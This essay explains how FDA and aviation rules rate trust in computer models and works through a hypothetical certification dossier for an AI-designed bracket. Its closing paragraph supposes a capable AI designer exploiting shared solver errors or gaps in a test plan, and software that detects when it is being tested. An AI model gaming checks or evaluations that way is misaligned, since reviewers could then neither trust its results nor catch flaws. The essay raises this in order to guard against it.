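The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) published guidance in November 2023 on computer models in applications for medical devices, building on a 2018 standard from the American Society of Mechanical Engineers. The applicant first states the question that the model will help to answer, then rates how much the decision relies on the model and how much harm a wrong decision could do. For example, a stress calculation has little influence if a laboratory will load-test every new bracket anyway, so it needs only modest supporting evidence, but far more if it replaces the test.

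The FDA's device guidance covers physics-based models but not standalone machine-learned ones. In January 2025, the agency proposed rating AI models used in decisions about drugs the same way that guidance rates physics-based models, by how much the model influences the decision and how serious the consequences of a wrong decision would be.

Aviation rules fill a different gap by setting out when a calculation is enough without a test. Under the US rules for large aircraft, a manufacturer may rely on structural analysis only if experience has shown the method to be reliable for that kind of structure. Otherwise it has to test. An unfamiliar AI-designed shape would therefore need testing, as it should, but the amount of testing could fall as the manufacturer gains experience with that family of shapes.

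Aviation's software guidance requires a tool to be qualified if it replaces or automates a required step and nobody verifies its output. The requirements are stricter for a tool that could introduce an error into the product than for one that could only fail to detect an error. By this reasoning, an AI reviewer needs qualification if its approval replaces a person's.

A bracket needs both the FDA's ratings and aviation's structural rule. The ratings cover the stakes but don't settle whether an old model suits a new shape. The structural rule covers how closely the new shape resembles earlier ones, but it applies the same principle to large and small parts.

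### A dossier for an AI-designed bracket

A hypothetical aluminium bracket holds a heavy piece of equipment to a frame with four bolts. An AI agent has designed its shape, a set of struts that branch and rejoin. All the numbers and test results below are illustrative.

The claim is that a bracket machined to drawing C from the specified alloy supports up to 3.0 kilonewtons (about the weight of 300 kg) in any direction within 30 degrees of vertical, for ten years, at temperatures between −40 and 70°C. This is detailed enough for a test to prove it wrong.

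**Limits.** These follow the pattern of the aircraft rules, which add a factor of 1.5 to the highest expected load.

| Condition | Requirement |
|---|---|
| 3.0 kN | No permanent bending, and less than 1 mm of movement |
| 4.5 kN for three seconds | No break |
| Highest local stress at 4.5 kN | At most 520 megapascals (MPa) |
| 20,000 ordinary loadings | No crack longer than 1 mm |

The stress limit is a strength that at least 99 percent of the alloy plate exceeds, with 95 percent confidence.

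**Solver evidence.** The team has measured the peak stress in 12 earlier brackets, none of which it used to tune the solver. The ratio of measured to predicted stress averages 1.01, with a standard deviation of 0.04. The allowance is therefore

$$1.01 + 2.74 \times 0.04 = 1.12$$

Vepco multiplied its standard deviation by only about 1.7 for the same coverage and confidence. The factor here is larger because 12 measurements give a much less precise estimate of the spread than thousands do.

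**Candidates tried.** The agent scored 8,000 shapes. The log includes every failed run and every change of settings. The team had agreed on at most three final submissions, and this is the second. The first moved too far under load.

**Range check.** The dossier compares the bracket with the 12 measured ones.

| Quantity | Measured brackets | New bracket | Inside? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thickness of struts | 3–12 mm | 3.4 mm at the thinnest | Yes |
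| Length of struts | 20–80 mm | 65 mm at the longest | Yes |
| Smallest corner radius | 1.5–6 mm | 2 mm | Yes |
| Length divided by thickness | up to 15 | 19 | **No** |

One strut is both long and thin. Its length and thickness are each within the range, but the combination is new. A slender strut can buckle sideways long before the metal breaks, and the list of limits doesn't cover buckling because the earlier brackets were too stocky for it to be a concern.

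For a straight strut with a square cross-section of side *a* and length *L*, free to turn at both ends, the buckling load is

$$P = \frac{\pi^2 E}{L^2}\cdot\frac{a^4}{12}$$

With *E* = 70,000 MPa, this gives 1.8 kN. The strut would carry 1.2 kN when the bracket holds its full 4.5 kN, which leaves a safety factor of 1.5. That is small, given that the formula assumes a perfectly straight strut. Thickening the strut to 4.5 mm triples its buckling load to 5.6 kN, brings the ratio down to 14 and adds less than 2 grams. The team makes the change, adds a buckling limit to the list and issues drawing D.

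**Second solver.** The team first recalculates drawing D with its own solver and smaller elements. At 3.0 kN, the peak stress is 276 MPa with the 2 mm elements that the agent used during the search, 288 with 1 mm elements and 291 with 0.5 mm ones. The changes shrink by a factor of four, so the value is settling near 292. Another team then works from the drawing, with a different program, and gets 298 MPa. Applying the allowance and the factor of 1.5 to the highest figure gives

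$$298 \times 1.12 \times 1.5 = 501 \text{ MPa}$$

which is 4 percent inside the limit. The agent's own figure would have given 464 MPa and an apparent margin of 12 percent. Finally, an outsider draws 59 load directions at random, and the second solver finds no broken limit in any of them.

**Physical test.** A laboratory takes three brackets from the production line and attaches strain gauges at eight points, including the thickened strut. The team hands over its predictions before the test. The readings lie between 5 percent below and 8 percent above the predictions, within the 12 percent allowance. All three brackets hold 4.5 kN for three seconds. The laboratory then increases the load until the brackets break, at 5.4, 5.6 and 5.7 kN.

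Three successful tests rule out, with 95 percent confidence, only a failure rate above 63 percent in mass-produced brackets. Showing by testing alone, at the same confidence level, that fewer than 1 percent would fail takes 299 tests without a failure. The three tests mainly confirm that the calculations are accurate for this shape. Confidence in the other brackets comes from alloy data and factory inspection.

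**Monitoring.** Some faults take months to develop, as Callaway's boron deposits did, so the company installs 50 brackets and inspects them for six months before it sells more. If a crack takes 6,000 loadings to grow from visible to dangerous, an inspection every 2,000 loadings gives at least two chances to find it in time. Serial numbers let the company recall a faulty batch.

**Grounds for rejection.** The team writes these down before it sees any results:

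- The stress keeps rising as the elements get smaller.
- The two solvers differ by more than 10 percent.
- A strain gauge reads more than 12 percent above its prediction, or a bracket fails a load test.
- A quantity lies outside the measured range, and no test covers it.
- The agent had access to the random load directions, or the log omits some of its runs.
- The third submission fails. The team then has to reconsider the requirements or the method instead of trying a fourth shape.

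The third-to-last ground concerns missing evidence and the next concerns the integrity of the process, so the bracket can fail on either even if the part is sound. This is deliberate, because the reviewers would have no way of knowing that the part was sound.

### Too slow, or too weak?

An AI agent can design a bracket in an hour, but this dossier takes weeks for the first bracket in a family. Later brackets of the same kind can reuse the solver evidence, the range and the material data, and each tested bracket adds to them. Each new design needs a range check and a second calculation, which a computer can finish in hours. The company can then load-test a random sample of designs instead of all of them, as aviation's rule on proven methods would allow. Software and circuits can be qualified faster still, because a proof checker doesn't need a laboratory.

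The saving disappears if the agent invents a new kind of structure every week, because the company would then have to go on testing each one. It may lose business to a less careful competitor, but no other step in the dossier would supply the missing evidence.

Others will object that the approach is too weak because a dossier covers only the hazards that someone thought of. Range checks partly address this. Nobody had listed buckling as a hazard, but the range check showed that the strut was unusual, which led someone to ask about buckling. Load tests address it better, since a bracket can break on the rig for a reason nobody predicted. Neither helps much with slow corrosion in an environment that the laboratory didn't reproduce.

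A more capable AI designer makes this objection stronger. It might find a shape that looks better than it is because of an error in both solvers, or exploit a gap in the test plan that the reviewers haven't noticed. The possible damage is limited for a bracket, because its function is simple and the laboratory can load it until it breaks. The objection is much harder to answer for a product that can't be tested under its worst conditions, such as a reactor in a severe accident or software that can detect when it is being tested. For such products, a company should keep the AI's designs close to those it has already measured, or give the search less freedom, even if that means giving up most of the predicted benefit.
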